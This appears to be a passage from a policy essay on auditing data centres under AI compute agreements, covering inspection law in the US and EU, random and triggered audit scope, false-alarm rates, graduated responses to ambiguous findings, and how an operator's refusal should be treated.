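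Inspectors who find evidence of another violation by chance can use it to open a new investigation. An inspector examining a chatbot could follow up records of an undeclared model found along the way. But if the inspector had asked to see the chatbot as a pretext for finding the model, a court might throw the evidence out. The same risk would arise if inspectors used a minor question about one tenant to search another. The AI Office could avoid this risk by naming both suspicions in its decision, but it would then have to tell the developer what it was looking for.

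In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm refused to admit a workplace-safety inspector who had no warrant. The Supreme Court sided with the owner but made inspection warrants fairly easy to get. The government could show either that it had evidence of a violation or that it had chosen the firm under a neutral plan. Choosing data centres at random would presumably count as a neutral plan.

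Businesses in "closely regulated" industries have less protection against warrantless inspections. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the court held that vehicle dismantling was such an industry and allowed police to carry out such an inspection at a Brooklyn junkyard. It required a substantial government interest and a need to inspect without warrants. The law also had to limit when, where and how inspectors could search, so that owners knew what to expect.

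*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) showed how narrow this exception is. Los Angeles required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, and owners who refused could be jailed. The Supreme Court struck the rule down because owners had no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before facing punishment. It listed only four industries that it had treated as closely regulated: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. Congress could try to add data centres through a detailed licensing law, but a regulator that relied on such a law might lose in court.

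In *Stoner v. California* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a hotel clerk couldn't consent to a search of a guest's room. A data centre with many tenants is fairly similar to a hotel. The provider's allocation log, which shows who rented which chips, resembles a guest register, while the tenants' data are more like the contents of the rooms. By analogy, a cloud provider could hand over its log but might not be able to let an auditor read a tenant's files.

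*Patel* also suggests a way to protect evidence during a dispute. If the police feared that an owner would alter the register, they could guard it until the hearing. An auditor could similarly seal a data centre's stored logs while a judge considered whether to open them, although the chips would keep running.

### Four ways to widen the scope

A law or treaty could fix a wide scope from the start, for example by requiring meters in every hall of every data centre with more than 10,000 chips. Auditors could then examine chips outside the declared run without first accusing the operator, and the readings would already exist when a question arose. Operators could plan for the cost, and the auditor couldn't single out a company it disliked. But every tenant would face some intrusion all the time, and governments might refuse to sign an agreement that opened so much to inspection at once. Widening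 the fixed scope therefore strengthens the case for collecting very little detail within it.

**Random selection** spreads the intrusion more thinly. The auditor checks declared runs as usual, then draws a few data centres for a much wider inspection. In the earlier example of deterrence, where the loss from being caught was nine times the gain from cheating, a 10% chance of detection was enough to make cheating unprofitable. If a wide inspection caught 95% of violations, the auditor would have to inspect

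0.10 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 10.5%

of data centres during each possible violation, or about 53 out of 500. The other 447 would be left alone. The draw would also be hard to portray as harassment, as long as both sides could check that it was fair. Its weakness is that it ignores evidence. An auditor with a credible tip about one campus wouldn't want to wait for its number to come up, and an undeclared site couldn't be in the draw at all.

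**A discrepancy can trigger each further step.** The AI Act already works partly this way for models, since the Commission can move from questions under Article 91 to an evaluation under Article 92 when the answers aren't enough. Tenants would keep their privacy unless evidence pointed to them, and the auditor could concentrate its staff where the records were inconsistent. However, an undeclared run would leave no discrepancy in the declared run's records, so the trigger would have to come from elsewhere, such as a power meter, a chip count or an employee. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers and another for complaints, according to Mätzler.

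An operator may also dispute whether a discrepancy is large enough to count. The agreement could reduce these disputes by setting a threshold in advance, for example 3% of a building's chip-hours, or 6.5 million chip-hours on the example campus over 90 days. An operator that knows the threshold also knows how much it can hide, so the auditor would need to be allowed to add up smaller discrepancies over several periods.

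**A judge or an expert panel could approve each request to widen an audit.** This protects operators and tenants best, because somebody with no stake in the investigation has to agree that the request is justified. The auditor can also cite the approval if the operator refuses. But a judge may know little about computing, and a government may not want to reveal the satellite image or informant behind its suspicion. A panel also takes time to convene, and one made up of two rival governments may never agree.

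Where national law requires a court's permission for an on-site inspection under Article 75a, EU law limits what the judge can review. The judge checks that any use of force wouldn't be arbitrary or excessive, and may ask what grounds the AI Office has for its suspicion, but can't ask whether the inspection is necessary or demand the AI Office's file. Only the Court of Justice can review whether the inspection decision is legal. This makes quick approval more likely, but gives an operator less protection before inspectors enter than a full hearing would.

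An audit can combine these methods. An auditor might have permanent access to power readings from the whole campus, count the chips in randomly chosen halls, and need a judge's approval only to examine a tenant's data.

### Ten false alarms for every real one

Whichever method the auditor uses, it will sometimes suspect an honest operator. Suppose that auditors carry out 500 audits in a year and only one of them covers a real violation. An audit detects a real violation 95% of the time, and wrongly raises an alarm about an honest data centre 2% of the time. On average, there will be

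1 × 0.95 = 0.95 true alarms

and

499 × 0.02 = 9.98 false alarms.

Although the audit is quite accurate, it raises about ten false alarms for each true one, so a flagged operator has only about a 9% chance of having broken the rules. If a government treated every alarm as proof, nearly all the operators it punished would have followed the rules.

The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on how common violations are. If 25 of the 500 audits covered a violation, about 71% of the alarms would be true. If an agreement deters almost everyone, that share falls, which could lead auditors to dismiss a true alarm.

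False alarms also build up over time. A data centre audited four times a year would have an 8% chance of at least one false alarm in a year and a 55% chance over ten years. Most honest operators would eventually have to explain a false alarm, so they have a strong interest in what happens after one.

If the auditor follows up every alarm with a different test that has the same error rates and makes unrelated mistakes, the expected number of false alarms falls from ten to 0.2, and the chance that an operator failing both tests broke the rules rises to about 82%. But the auditor then misses about 10% of violations instead of 5%. Only about 11 of the 500 data centres would need the second test, so it could be more expensive and intrusive than the first.

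A power meter and a classifier that uses network traffic may not be so independent in practice, because an honest developer's unusual training method might produce misleading results from both. Staff interviews or a replay of the disputed work would be better second checks, because an unusual power pattern shouldn't affect them.

### What to do with an ambiguous finding

Baker and colleagues set out a series of increasingly severe responses to evidence that is suspicious but inconclusive. In the hypothetical account of the example campus, 4 million chip-hours were unexplained, enough for a little over half the EU threshold. The responses might go as follows:

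1. The auditor asks the operator to explain. The operator might produce repair records that account for half of the missing time. Baker and colleagues point to standing commissions of experts in arms control, which can deal with misunderstandings and technical breaches before they become political.
2. The auditor investigates the doubtful area more closely. It could take more samples from the chips concerned or interview more of the people who ran them. This takes the operator's time too, which gives it a reason to keep better records. The IAEA sometimes responds to unclear findings by having a facility's whole inventory measured again, which is slow and expensive.
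3. The two sides allow more intrusive checks. Instead of receiving only a "pass" or "fail", the auditor might receive a few kilobytes of results. People could then examine the declared work directly, starting with the operator's own employees. In the last resort the auditor would read the code itself, at the cost of the operator's secrecy.
4. The auditor demands that some or all of the chips stop while it investigates.

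A pause stops any violation on the known chips, although work at a hidden site could continue. At $2 per chip-hour, pausing all 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million a day, or about $67 million for two weeks. If every alarm in the 500-audit example led to a two-week pause at a campus of this size, honest operators would lose about $670 million a year. Pausing only the doubtful chips would be much cheaper, and an auditor that had already tried the milder steps would need to order pauses far less often.

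The Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence suggests that the provider has broken the rules. This would stop a developer from selling a dangerous model in the EU, but the developer could still use the same chips to train another one.

For a treaty, it may be harder to settle who decides when to move from one step to the next. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review of Plan A, argues that the plan has "no actual decision procedures". The plan explains in detail how the United States and China could see each other's computing and destroy it if the deal failed, but says very little about how they would settle a disagreement before then. In one episode of its scenario, American and Chinese regulators disagree over whether a new training technique is safe. The dispute reaches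 the two presidents, who bargain and threaten each other until they agree to ban the technique.

The review argues that agreements are supposed to replace this kind of bargaining, as the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement procedure was meant to. It doubts that the gap is an oversight, because any procedure that suited Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing, and vice versa. It also questions the comparison with nuclear deterrence, because radar can show that a missile is in the air, while evidence of dangerous AI work may be a disputed expert judgement. Ten false alarms for each true one would make that problem worse.

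One of the plan's authors replied that the AI Futures Project had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. The author argued that even a loosely organised deal, in which countries could see each other's research and handled disputes case by case, would be better than the present situation. That may be true once the deal exists, but the critic answered that leaders would hesitate to expose their economies to a rival without knowing how the two sides would settle disputes.

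The criticism is about disputes over which AI work to allow, but it also applies to audits. Plan A's auditors could enter licensed data centres and might find 4 million unexplained chip-hours. The plan doesn't specify whose view would prevail if the operator's government called this a measurement error and the other government called it a secret training run. The two countries could at least agree beforehand on the size of discrepancy that triggers each step and on deadlines for answering. They would then have fewer decisions to make during a crisis, although they could still argue about the measurement.

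### What refusal should count as

Even honest operators may refuse access to protect a customer's data or a military secret, or because they believe the request goes too far. It therefore matters whether others presume a violation when an operator refuses, or treat the refusal only as a breach in itself.

Take the roughly 11 operators who set off alarms in the 500-audit example. Suppose that an operator in violation would refuse a wider inspection 80% of the time, and an honest one 10% of the time. These rates are guesses, but with them, the chance that a refusing operator is in violation is

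(0.95 × 0.8) ÷ (0.95 × 0.8 + 9.98 × 0.1) ≈ 43%.

A refusal raises the probability that the operator is dishonest nearly fivefold, from 9%, but the operator is still slightly more likely to be honest than not. The refusal would justify a penalty for refusing and perhaps a pause on the chips in question. Without other evidence, it would not be proof of an illegal training run.

EU law treats refusal mainly as an offence in itself. The Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of its turnover for failing to answer a request or give access to a model, according to the text of Article 101 in Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)*, without first showing that the provider broke another rule. For AI systems under Article 75a, the AI Office can also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day that it resists an inspection. A company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a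 year, or €100 million a day, could owe up to €5 million a day. After 90 days, it could owe up to €450 million, over 30 times what a training run at the EU threshold costs. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the penalty.

American law gives more weight to when an operator refuses. After *Patel*, a business outside the closely regulated industries must have a chance to get a demand reviewed before the government punishes it for refusing. Refusing before that review shouldn't count against the operator, but an operator that still refuses after a judge has upheld the demand is defying a court.

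An international agreement could make the same distinction. The operator or its government would have a few days to object and propose another way to answer the auditor's question, while the auditor kept the logs under seal. A panel would then rule on whether the request was within the agreed scope and whether the alternative would be good enough. Continued refusal would be a breach, and the other parties could draw their own conclusions about how the chips had been used.

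If the United States and China each held a veto on that panel, either could block a ruling against its own companies. Neutral members could break the tie, but both countries might be reluctant to give outsiders that power over their data centres. They could instead agree that an inspection goes ahead unless the panel rules otherwise by a deadline, much as a chemical-weapons challenge inspection does unless enough states vote to stop it. A country could still refuse to admit the inspectors, but it could no longer claim that the matter was undecided.
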